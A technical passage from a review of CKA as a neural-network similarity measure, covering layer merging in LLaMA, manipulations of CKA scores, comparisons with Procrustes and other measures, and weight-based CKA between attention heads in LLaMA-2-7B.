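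They offer two explanations for the patches. Each layer's update may be small compared with the stream, which agrees with the calculation above but does not make the layers redundant. Alternatively, neighboring layers may receive similar training signals and learn equivalent functions, which would make them redundant. The CKA scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

The method uses CKA only to motivate the idea and to choose which layers to protect. These are the first two and the last, which had low CKA scores with the others. The method uses cosine similarity to decide which layers to merge. The algorithm starts near the top of the network and merges a layer with the one below it. It then runs ten text samples through the original and merged models and compares their final hidden states. If the similarity is above a threshold, the algorithm extends the merger down by another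 layer. Otherwise it finalizes the current merger and starts a new one further down.

To merge layers i to j, the method adds to the weights of layer i the differences between each later layer and layer i:

θ* = θᵢ + (θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + … + (θⱼ − θᵢ).

For two layers, this leaves θᵢ₊₁, so merging a pair is the same as deleting the lower layer. For six layers, it gives the sum of the upper five minus four times the lowest. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), lists the mergers. To remove about 20% of LLaMA2-7B, the method merged layers 25 to 30 into one layer and layers 10 and 11 into another. Most of the reduction came from the deeper layers, where the search begins.

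After merging, Ding and colleagues briefly retrained the models on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers. They compared the results with five other methods on seven tests of commonsense reasoning. LLM-Pruner, FLAP and Wanda-sp remove parts of layers, while SLEB and Shortened-LLM remove whole ones. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the 13B results taken from the earlier version:

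| Model | Share removed | Original model | Sliding-Window Merging | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20% | 66.8 | 61.9 | 60.7 (Wanda-sp) |
| LLaMA2-7B | 35% | 66.8 | 51.9 | 52.4 (LLM-Pruner) |
| Vicuna-7B | 20% | 65.9 | 62.6 | 61.7 (FLAP) |
| Vicuna-7B | 35% | 65.9 | 56.3 | 54.6 (LLM-Pruner) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 20% | 70.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 (LLM-Pruner) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 35% | 70.2 | 57.7 | 56.9 (Shortened-LLM) |
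| LLaMA2-13B | 20% | 69.3 | 65.5 | 65.0 (Shortened-LLM) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 35% | 69.3 | 59.7 | 59.7 (LLM-Pruner) |
| Vicuna-13B | 20% | 68.3 | 65.8 | 65.0 (FLAP) |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 68.3 | 59.6 | 60.1 (Shortened-LLM) |

Sliding-Window Merging won seven of the ten comparisons, usually by about a point, and tied in one. It lost to two other methods on LLaMA2-7B at 35% and to three on Vicuna-13B at 35%. The paper's text overstates its lead on LLaMA2-7B at 20%. It reports a lead of 2.7 points over the "best-performing" LLM-Pruner, but Wanda-sp did better than LLM-Pruner there and trailed Sliding-Window Merging by 1.2 points.

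Retraining accounts for much of the final accuracy. With 20% of LLaMA2-13B removed, retraining raised the merged model's score from 56.6% to 65.5% and LLM-Pruner's from 62.1% to 64.5%. On LLaMA3-8B, LLM-Pruner was also ahead before retraining. The merged layers may therefore be a good starting point for further training, but without retraining they were often a poor substitute for the originals.

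The gain in speed is clearer. With 35% of LLaMA2-7B removed, the merged model produced 68 tokens per second, compared with 47 for the original. The three methods that remove parts of layers slowed the model to between 23 and 31 tokens per second. At the same total reduction of 35%, using merging for about a third of the reduction and LLM-Pruner for the rest gave 55.8% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for LLM-Pruner alone.

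### Letting CKA choose the layers

These results can't show whether CKA picks the right layers, since cosine similarity made the choices. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared CKA with a test of function. The test exchanges the weights of two layers and measures how much the model's predictions change. In Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model, the two approaches chose different layers to remove. The measure of damage was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text:

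| Layers removed | Rise in perplexity, chosen by CKA | Rise in perplexity, chosen by exchange test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 10.2% |

This result comes from one model, but it is consistent with the reasons for doubt above. If many layers score close to 1 because they share a dominant component, which layer looks most redundant depends on tiny differences in the scores, and those differences may have little to do with function.

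Garcia also found that the answer depends on the kind of redundancy. Copying one layer's weights over another's tests whether the first can replace the second, while swapping the two tests whether their order matters. CKA does not measure either property. Choosing layers by the swap test did several times less damage to Qwen3-8B than choosing them by the replacement test, but the two tests did about equally well on Llama-3.1-8B.

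CKA maps are more reliable for showing the broad pattern of similarity than for choosing individual layers. In the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium, nine of the ten most interchangeable pairs of layers were within layers 4 to 8. Replacing one of the first two layers with the other changed the model's predictions about 70 times as much as the same replacement within the most interchangeable pair. CKA maps also typically show similar layers in the middle and a distinctive layer at the start.

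Some recent methods do use CKA to select layers for removal. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) applies it to models that control robots. It groups consecutive layers whose CKA with the previous layer exceeds a threshold, keeps the first layer of each group and considers the others for removal. This rule can miss small changes that add up across layers. In the earlier calculation with 24 updates, every layer has a CKA of at least 0.99 with the one before it, so a threshold of 0.95 would put them all in one group, even though the last layer has a CKA of only 0.81 with the first.

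Any method for choosing which layers to remove also needs to be compared with random removal, which can be surprisingly competitive in large models. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) therefore uses random removal as a baseline, along with CKA between neighboring layers. If a model has many layers it can spare, a method may succeed without being particularly good at identifying them.

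### Speech models

The best evidence for interpreting blocks as redundancy comes from speech models. In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 12 or 24 layers to recognize 35 spoken words. CKA maps showed two blocks in each model, one covering the first two-thirds to three-quarters of the layers and the other the last four or five.

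Mutual nearest neighbors, the measure from the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, showed the same two blocks. That measure counts every example equally, so a few dominant recordings could not have produced the blocks on their own. Small updates could still have produced them, because they leave most neighbors unchanged.

Dorszewski and colleagues then deleted layers without retraining, choosing those that changed the representation least, as measured by cosine similarity or mutual nearest neighbors. The models kept 95% of their accuracy after losing 25–42% of their layers. Deleting layers in order from the front, while keeping the first, worked almost as well for a while. But accuracy collapsed once either block was gone, and in one of the larger models it collapsed once half of the first block was gone. Identifying the blocks was therefore useful, because scores between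 neighboring layers would not have shown that the model needed some layers from each block, even though many were dispensable.

This may not extend far to harder tasks. The researchers also replaced the entire stack of transformer layers with one or two small trained layers, and most of these reduced models kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. When they removed the stack without replacing it, a linear classifier on the remaining early part of the network reached 79% accuracy. Telling 35 words apart evidently requires little of what the transformer layers compute, so a layer that is redundant for this task may still be necessary for transcribing a conversation.

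## Changing the score without changing what the network does

People usually compare layers to find out whether they do the same thing, but CKA only measures how similarly they arrange examples. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) deliberately changed the arrangement without changing what the network does. They moved some of a layer's points without affecting how well a classifier could use them, and they retrained networks to produce maps of CKA scores between layers that they had chosen.

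### Moving some of the points

Take a centered layer X and make a copy in which a fraction ρ of the examples stay where they are, while the others all move a distance c in the same direction. Davari and colleagues prove that as c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

ρ / (1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / V · √γ.

Here m is the average position of the examples that stayed, V is the average squared distance of all examples from the center, and γ is the participation ratio of X. The limit does not depend on the direction of the move.

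As the moved examples get farther away, the copy varies almost entirely along one direction, which separates the examples that moved from those that stayed. CKA gives that direction nearly all the weight, so the score approaches the CKA between X and a single neuron that has one output for the examples that moved and another for the rest. If the truck in the toy layer moves far away, the limit is 0.98, because this neuron separates the truck from the animals and the toy layer mostly did that already. If the dog moves away instead, the limit is 0.20.

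Shrinking all activations reduces ‖m‖² and V by the same factor, so it doesn't change the limit. This undercuts one reason Davari and colleagues give for expecting a small limit in practice, which is that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. But the limit is tiny for a single outlier. Swapping the two groups in the formula doesn't change the result, so we can treat the outlier as the one example that stayed. The first factor is then 1/(n − 1), or about 0.0001 for 10,000 images.

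A small example shows how far an outlier has to move. Suppose a layer has two neurons and sees 100 examples. Neuron 1 outputs −1 for half of them and 1 for the other half, and neuron 2 always outputs 0. In a copy of this layer, neuron 2 outputs c for one example from the second half. A classifier that reads only neuron 1 separates the two halves perfectly in both layers, but CKA falls quickly:

| Outlier's activation, c | CKA with the original layer |
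|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

At c = 10, the outlier contributes about as much variance as all 100 examples do along neuron 1, because variance grows with the square of the distance.

An outlier shared by both layers raises their CKA, as the dominant images behind the block structure do. If a second layer splits the 100 examples into halves unrelated to the first split, the CKA between the two layers is 0. Giving both layers the same outlier at c = 20 raises it to 0.94.

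Davari and colleagues tested larger moves on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. This changed nothing within either cube and kept the two separate, but linear CKA soon fell below 0.2, which agrees with the theorem's limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA fell too, except with the smallest bandwidth.

They also used real activations, from the last layer before the output of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They found the boundaries that best separated the classes, then moved the activations for a subset of the images in a direction that crossed none of those boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly 0, even though a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one image out of 10,000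 also lowered CKA drastically, but they had to be moved much farther.

It is debatable whether these low scores are errors. The gap between the two cubes originally accounts for less than 1% of the variance, and after a long move it accounts for nearly all of it, so CKA correctly registers a large change in geometry. But a low score doesn't imply that the change affects a classifier or the next layer. The move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights don't respond to the direction of the move.

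Real networks differ in whether they have such dominant directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two components held 50–90% of the variance there. In Llama-3-8B, activations grew gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. In models of this kind, it took hundreds of components to account for the same share of the variance. CKA scores from the two kinds of model are therefore hard to compare.

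### Retraining a network to change its layer map

Davari and colleagues then changed the networks themselves. They chose a target layer map and further trained an already trained network to reproduce its original outputs while bringing its map closer to the target. The training program automatically gave the map less weight whenever accuracy fell by more than a set amount.

One experiment raised the CKA between the first and last layers, and another raised it between all layers. Accuracy fell only slightly in both. Further experiments made the CKA maps of wide ResNet-34 networks look almost identical to the map of a thin one, which removed the block structure with little change in performance. The maps kept their altered appearance on tissue scans, which the networks had never seen in training. Results were similar with a vision transformer and with RBF CKA.

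Training did not specify how the networks should change their scores. A plot of the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar showed that part of a single class had moved far away from everything else. This shift exploits the same weakness that the theorem describes.

These experiments show that neither a network's layer map nor its behavior determines the other. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading maps, since these networks were explicitly trained to produce them. Davari and colleagues say the problematic changes may never occur in many applications, but they advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown.

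Lowering CKA can be just as uninformative. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) penalized the CKA between models to try to make them work differently. The penalty made language models' representations dissimilar, but their outputs remained very similar, and so did the gradients of their prediction errors. In image classification, the penalty also changed the gradients. The paper attributes this difference to image networks having spare capacity, while language models need most of theirs for the task and so lower CKA in an easier way thatLeaves their outputs much the same. Anyone who trains on a CKA score therefore needs to check the network's behavior separately.

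### Sensitivity to lost information

Ding and colleagues asked how well similarity measures respond to changes not designed to manipulate the score. They borrowed two requirements from medical and statistical testing. A measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a representation can be used for, and specific, meaning that other changes don't affect it.

When components were deleted from BERT's last layer, PWCCA registered the change once 55% of them were gone, the orthogonal Procrustes distance at about 85%, and CKA at 97%. The Procrustes distance measures the mismatch left after the best rotation. By the time it registered the change, accuracy at judging movie reviews had fallen from 80% to 70%.

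A short calculation shows why CKA reacts so late. If we delete some components of a layer and compare the result with the original, then

CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the kept components / Σ λᵢ² over all components),

where λᵢ is the variance along component i. The corresponding Procrustes similarity has the same form but with λᵢ in place of λᵢ². Suppose a layer has 768 components, as BERT's does, and the variance of the i-th is proportional to 1/i. Keeping only the top 23 discards 97% of the components and almost half of the variance. The Procrustes similarity falls to 0.72, but CKA is still 0.99.

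Ding and colleagues also built a broader benchmark. For each set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. They then calculated the rank correlation between every other representation's distance from the reference and its shortfall in accuracy. These are the results for BERT models:

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
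| Layer depth, starting weights | Movie reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components, starting weights | Movie reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs that defeat a common shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA had the highest correlation of the three measures when the differences came mostly from depth, and the lowest when they came from deleted components. In the third row, models with similar accuracy on ordinary sentences differed widely on the difficult ones, and all three measures partly detected these differences from ordinary sentences alone. None did well in the last two rows. Procrustes was always close to the best measure, so it is sensible to use it alongside CKA.

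In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. As they did so, they tested whether a classifier could read the monkey's task from the artificial data. For one set of recordings, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the artificial data still held less information about the task than the recordings did. Optimizing CKA captured the largest component first and smaller ones only at very high scores, whereas optimizing Procrustes captured the smaller ones much earlier.

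The score at which the artificial data held most of the task information also varied. On one set of recordings, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. Even with a single measure, Procrustes, it was about 0.5 on one set and 0.8 on another. So no fixed threshold, such as 0.9, can separate good matches from bad ones.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

High scores can also arise without outliers or deleted components. Davari and colleagues trained one network normally on CIFAR-10 and another on random labels, which it could only memorize, and left a third untrained. The early layers of all three had high CKA with one another, even though their filters looked very different and linear classifiers trained on these layers differed in accuracy. The researchers used the unbiased estimator, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

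*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* attributes such scores to the inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to get similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network, so the networks' Gram matrices agree because both resemble the Gram matrix of the pixels. In one illustration, two ResNets with heavy random noise added to their weights had a first-layer CKA of 0.99. A pretrained ResNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95. (With just 20 images, sample-size bias probably raised both figures.)

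The proposed correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can predict. If K⁰ is the Gram matrix of the inputs and K that of a layer, the corrected matrix is

K − αK⁰,

with α chosen by linear regression to make the remainder as small as possible. The remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have, so the method removes them before calculating CKA. In the illustration, the score of the noisy networks fell to 0.43 and that of the related networks to 0.72, which reverses their order.

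Suppose two layers' Gram matrices each consist of K⁰ plus a part unique to that layer, with half the norm of K⁰. If the three parts are orthogonal, the layers' CKA is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80, although they share only the inherited K⁰. The correction reduces it to 0.

The study tested whether each score could distinguish pairs of trained ResNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, from pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, the corrected score identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers randomized the networks. From the fifth block on, neither score worked. The correction assumes that the inputs' influence is linear and adds to everything else, which is less plausible after many layers.

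Other gains from the correction were uneven. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on text in four languages and checked whether its representations changed more for languages less like English. The correction raised the rank correlation from −0.36 to 0.92. But when they used similarity to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted images, it raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

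Whether similarity inherited from the inputs counts as an error depends on the question. Two early layers that both preserve the pixel structure do arrange images alike, and ordinary CKA correctly measures that similarity. The correction, or a comparison with untrained networks, is better for studying what the networks have learned. However, the correction also removes learned similarity that happens to resemble the structure of the inputs.

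### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

The case for a link between CKA and function comes from Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Decoding means predicting some property of the examples from a layer's activations. Let z list the values to predict, one per example. A linear decoder multiplies the activations by weights w to give the predictions Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximize

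zᵀXw / n − b‖w‖² / 2,

which rewards predictions that line up with the target and penalizes large weights. The best weights are Xᵀz / (nb), so the predictions are XXᵀz / (nb). Each example's prediction is thus a sum of all the target values, weighted by that example's similarity to the others.

Doing the same with layer Y and taking the dot product of the two sets of predictions gives zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz, up to a constant. If the targets are random and uncorrelated, with equal variance, the average of this product is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing this average by the geometric mean of the corresponding averages for X with itself and Y with itself gives CKA exactly. A high CKA therefore means that these decoders make similar predictions on average over random tasks. The same argument gives CCA if the penalty applies to the size of the predictions instead of the size of the weights.

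This gives CKA a functional meaning, but a limited one, because these decoders may predict their targets poorly. In the toy layer, a decoder for telling the cat from the dog has targets of 1 for the cat, −1 for the dog and 0 for the truck. Multiplying these targets by the Gram matrix gives predictions proportional to 2, 0 and −2. The decoder mainly separates the cat from the truck, because the layer's activations differ most between those two. Without the penalty, a decoder reading the same two neurons could predict the targets perfectly.

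The average can also hide disagreement on the task that matters. Harvey and colleagues show how to compute the best and worst agreement over all targets, and suggest choosing specific targets when the comparison concerns a particular task. They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar predictions on average, while the reverse holds only if the two Gram matrices differ in few directions. Consistent with this, Cloos and colleagues found that high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA on the data they tested, but not the reverse.

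### How CKA ranks among other measures

The ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues tests whether 24 measures respond to known differences between models. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for networks that process graphs. The table compares it with Jaccard similarity, the best measure for image models, which divides the number of nearest neighbors that two representations share by the number that appear in either. The results are for BERT on movie reviews and ResNet-18 on photographs:

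| Test | BERT, CKA | BERT, Jaccard | ResNet-18, CKA | ResNet-18, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Tracks differences in predictions | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Detects training on random labels | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detects reliance on planted shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detects altered training examples | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
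| Tracks distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The other rows measure how well the scores separate groups of models, where 1 is a perfect result.

CKA is useful for distinguishing models trained on different data, but much weaker at distinguishing models that differ only in their random seed. This is true even in language, where CKA ranks first overall, though the measures it outranks also do poorly on these tests. Except in the test of distance between layers, the benchmark covers only the last hidden layer, so the ranking may not hold for other layers.

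Studies of current language models have found closer links between CKA and behavior. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gave 17 models different system prompts, the general instructions that precede a conversation, and used CKA to measure how deeply the prompts changed each model's representations. Models with deeper changes also produced more varied outputs (rank correlation 0.76). CKA and Procrustes scores had a correlation of 0.99 in this study, so the theoretical differences between the two measures don't always matter. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) likewise reports consistent trends linking CKA to how models behave together, across four versions of the score.

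But correlations across whole models don't guarantee that CKA can identify which inputs two models will disagree on. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) split ImageNet photographs by whether pairs of models made the same prediction. Measures that compare all examples at once gave higher similarity scores on the photographs where the models disagreed. Only Jaccard similarity was slightly lower on those photographs.

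### Proposed replacements

Large distances cause many of these problems, so one remedy is to ignore them. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), which keeps only each example's similarities to its k nearest neighbors and sets the rest to zero. The similarities fall with distance, at a rate that MKA adjusts for each example so that every row of the table has the same sum. An outlier then has no more influence than any other example. MKA then centers the rows and takes the cosine between the two tables, as CKA does.

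Islam and colleagues moved two clusters apart, much as Davari and colleagues had done with their cubes. CKA fell, but MKA settled at a constant, higher value. On a selection of ReSi's models and data sets, MKA ranked best for images, CKA ranked best for language, and several neighbor-based methods tied for graphs. A simpler variant, which applies RBF CKA only to nearest neighbors, matched or beat MKA in many cases but was more sensitive to the choice of k. In a ResNet-50, the block structure was fainter with the simpler variant and disappeared from the later layers with MKA.

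MKA gains this robustness by discarding information. Two layers could arrange the same tight clusters of dogs, cats and trucks completely differently, and the difference would barely affect their MKA score. This helps if the distances between clusters are accidental, but it hides useful information if they reflect which classes a network treats as related. MKA is therefore better used alongside CKA than as a replacement for it.

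Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to remove the dominant directions before calculating CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares language models' activations on clean and altered text, drops the five neurons with the highest variance. This limits the influence of a few extreme neurons, but the score is no longer invariant to rotation, because rotating a layer changes which neurons have the highest variance. Removing the top principal components instead would preserve the invariance. Either way, the discarded directions may be important to the network, so it makes sense to report the score both with and without them.

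Other recent proposals address different weaknesses. *Centered Kernel Distance* replaces the cosine between two centered Gram matrices with a distance whose estimation error it can bound whatever the number of dimensions. This helps with small samples, but a few very large entries can still dominate the distance. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a measure based on ranks, mainly because the common measures work poorly on strongly curved arrangements of points. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) replaces geometry with information, counting two representations as equivalent if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. By that definition alone, any reversible distortion of a layer is equivalent to the original, even if it makes the information much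 harder to extract.

### Inferences from high and low scores

If two layers have a CKA of exactly 1, they are rotated and rescaled copies of each other on the examples tested, so a linear classifier for one can be converted into an equally good classifier for the other. Scores just below 1 support a much weaker conclusion. By the deletion formula, a layer can lose a direction whose eigenvalue is 14% of √Σλᵢ² and still have a CKA of 0.99 with the original, or lose one whose eigenvalue is 44% of it and still have a CKA of 0.90. If a single direction accounts for nearly all the remaining variance, the lost direction could have had about 14% or 48% as much variance as that one, which is easily enough to carry information that a task needs.

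With enough examples, a high score justifies the claim that two layers largely agree along their directions of greatest variance, but not the claims that they learned the same features or that one can replace the other. Comparing the score with that of untrained networks tests the claim about learned features, and swapping or removing the layers tests the claim about replacement.

A low score shows that two layers are not close to being rotated copies of each other, but not that they contain different information or do different work. Outliers and shifted clusters can lower the score, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points to rescaled and duplicated features as another cause. Replacing one neuron with ten copies adds no information but multiplies its contribution to the Gram matrix by ten. Before interpreting a low score, researchers can recalculate it without the most extreme examples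 and check how well each layer predicts the other by linear regression. If both predictions are accurate on new examples, the layers contain much the same linearly accessible information, and the low score reflects differences in how strongly they represent each part of it.

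## Comparing the key and value weights of heads in LLaMA-2-7B

Weight CKA compares the weight matrices of two attention heads instead of their outputs. Chen and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, to find heads they could merge to save memory.

When a model like LLaMA-2-7B generates text, it stores the key and value that each head computed for every earlier token, to avoid recomputing them. In LLaMA-2-7B, this KV cache takes half a megabyte per token. Chen and colleagues put it at 64 gigabytes for four texts of 32,000 tokens each, or 4.7 times the size of the model's weights. If several heads had nearly the same key or value weights, the model might be able to store one copy of the keys or values for all of them.

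### Coordinates in place of examples

Each head's key matrix has 4,096 rows, one for every coordinate of the residual stream, and 128 columns, one for every number in the key. Its value matrix has the same shape. For heads i and j of the same layer, Chen and colleagues give the formula

CKA(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) = ‖WᵢᵀWⱼ‖²_F / (‖WᵢᵀWᵢ‖_F · ‖WⱼᵀWⱼ‖_F),

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are both key matrices or both value matrices. This is linear CKA with weights instead of activations. The 4,096 coordinates take the place of the examples, and the 128 head dimensions take the place of the neurons.

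The coordinates can serve as examples. If a head receives an artificial input with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 everywhere else, the key it computes is the matching row of its key matrix. The matrix is therefore the activation matrix for 4,096 such inputs, and weight CKA compares how two heads respond to them. It counts each coordinate equally, but on real text the residual stream varies much more along some directions than others. LLaMA also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before the heads receive it. The formula omits these factors, but multiplying each row by its factor first would include them.

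Despite the name, the printed formula has no centering step, so it is strictly the older, uncentered alignment of Cristianini and colleagues. Centering would subtract each column's average over the 4,096 coordinates, which removes the head's response to a constant added to every coordinate of the residual stream. In GPT-2 this would be harmless, because the normalization before each attention layer already subtracts the average of a token's coordinates, though the equivalence is exact only if the normalization's learned factors have been folded into the weights. LLaMA's normalization only rescales, so the constant direction is like any of the others and there is no special reason to remove it.

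Omitting the centering probably matters little, because centering weights that scatter around zero removes only about one part in 4,096 of their total squared size. It would matter if the column averages were well away from zero. For example, if they were 0.3 times as large as the spread of the weights, two unrelated heads would score about 0.5 without centering.

### The similarity maps

Chen and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of heads within each layer and drew the results as 32-by-32 grids. They describe clusters of heads with high similarity within each cluster and low similarity between clusters. Layer 0, the first, had few clusters, while layer 21 had many. Within a layer, value heads formed more clusters and were more similar to one another than key heads were.

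The range of scores differed considerably from one grid to the next. These are the lowest values marked on the color scales, which all go up to 1:

| Layer | Key heads | Value heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 21 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

To compare layers, Chen and colleagues define a layer's redundancy as the average score over all pairs of its H heads:

Redundancy = 2 / (H(H − 1)) · Σ CKA(Wᵢ, Wⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

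Each layer has 32 heads, which make 496 pairs. Redundancy was lower in the first and last layers than in the middle, and much higher for values than for keys. (In the slides for their conference talk, Chen and colleagues described the depth pattern slightly differently, with sparse similarity in the first layers and more redundancy in the later ones.) They concluded that a smaller model should keep more heads in the layers with low redundancy and could compress values more than keys.

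An average over pairs is a poor guide to how many heads one could remove from a layer. Suppose the 32 heads form eight groups of four identical heads, and heads from different groups are unrelated and score 0.03. Only 48 of the 496 pairs lie within a group, so the redundancy is 0.12, even though 24 of the 32 matrices are copies. A layer in which every pair scores 0.12 has the same redundancy but no copies. The grids show the difference between these two layers.

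Ding and colleagues, who looked for layers to merge, also found the most similarity in the middle of LLaMA-2-7B. The two findings don't confirm each other, because they compared the activations of different layers, which shortcuts make similar. The comparison of heads uses weights instead of activations, and no shortcut connects two heads in the same layer.

### Unrelated heads and the transposed matrix

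A score of 0.6 should be compared with the score that unrelated heads would get. The random baseline for n examples and p neurons is p / (n + p), which gives 128 / 4,224 = 0.03 for matrices of this shape. The baseline is low because each head reads only 128 directions out of 4,096, so any direction that one head reads has, on average, only 1/32 of its squared length within the space that an unrelated head reads.

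The baseline also varies little. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) derive the distribution of the overlap between random subspaces. For LLaMA-2-7B's dimensions, their formula gives an average overlap of 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.0003. This overlap would equal the score from Chen and colleagues' formula if each head's weights were equally large in all its directions. In that case, even a score of 0.05 would be far above chance.

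Trained heads can still overlap for uninteresting reasons, such as all putting large weights on the same few coordinates. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn that the random distribution may not be a sound basis for significance tests, and recommend baselines drawn from the model's own weights. A simple one can be made by shuffling the rows of one head's matrix, as Gröger and colleagues shuffle examples.

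All this assumes that the coordinates are the rows. If someone enters the matrices the other way round, with 128 rows and 4,096 columns, the head dimensions become the examples and the coordinates become the neurons. The formula still gives a number between 0 and 1, but it measures a different similarity, and the baseline becomes 4,096 / 4,224 = 0.97.

The two versions behave differently in a small example with a four-coordinate stream and three heads of two dimensions each. Head A reads coordinate 1 into its first dimension with a weight of 3, and coordinate 2 into its second dimension with a weight of 1. Head B is head A with its two dimensions swapped. Head C has the same weights as head A but reads coordinates 3 and 4.

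| Comparison | Coordinates as rows | Transposed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the dimensions of a head's keys and queries in the same way doesn't change which tokens the head attends to, so the first version correctly scores A and B as identical. It also correctly scores A and C as completely dissimilar, because they read different parts of the stream. The transposed version gives the opposite result in both cases.

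The swap is a special case of a rotation. The first version is invariant to rotation within a head, just as CKA on activations is invariant to rotation of a layer's neurons. The transposed version compares the 128-by-128 tables WᵢᵀWᵢ and WⱼᵀWⱼ entry by entry. Each table records how large each head dimension's weights are and how the dimensions correlate. Rotating one head changes only that head's table.

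The effect of rotation also shows what the transposed score mostly measures. If we rotate one of the heads at random, the average transposed score is

√(γᵢγⱼ) / 128,

where γ is the participation ratio of a head's weights, roughly the number of its 128 directions that it really uses. This follows because the average of tr(A·RBRᵀ) over all rotations R is tr(A)·tr(B) / 128, for any two symmetric tables A and B of this size. With the coordinates as rows, heads that read random directions average √(γᵢγⱼ) / 4,096 instead. For two unrelated heads with the same γ, the averages are:

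| Directions used, γ | Coordinates as rows | Transposed |
|---|---|---|
| 124 (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

In the transposed version, two heads score close to 1 whenever both spread their weights evenly over all their dimensions, even if they read nothing in common. Heads that concentrate their weights on a few dimensions tend to score low against most others, so a layer with both kinds of head would appear to contain a cluster of the heads with evenly spread weights.

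### Which version produced the maps

In their paper, Chen and colleagues describe the sensible version. They define a head's matrices as having 4,096 rows and 128 columns, and with that shape the printed formula compares what the heads read from the stream. But PyTorch, the software library behind most LLaMA code, stores the matrices with 128 rows and 4,096 columns. Applying the printed formula to the stored matrices would give the transposed score without raising an error. According to the paper's checklist, the complete code was not yet public, so readers can't tell from the text alone which version they ran.

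The scores themselves point towards the transposed version. In layer 21, the color scale for value heads starts at about 0.9. Suppose that every pair of the 32 value heads did score at least 0.9 with the coordinates as rows. We can then put a limit on how many directions the whole layer reads. Scale the heads so that each table WᵢWᵢᵀ has a Frobenius norm of 1. The trace of each table is then at most √128, and the squared norm of their sum is at least 32 + 992 × 0.9 = 925. The participation ratio of the 32 value matrices together is therefore at most

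(32 × √128)² / 925 ≈ 142.

Random weights of the same shape would have a participation ratio of about 2,048. So either the 32 heads read almost the same 128 directions out of 4,096, or a few very large directions common to all of them dominate the scores. Both are possible, but either would be striking enough to deserve its own report. In the transposed version, unrelated heads score 0.9 or more if each uses at least 115 of its 128 directions, so a score that high needs no such explanation.

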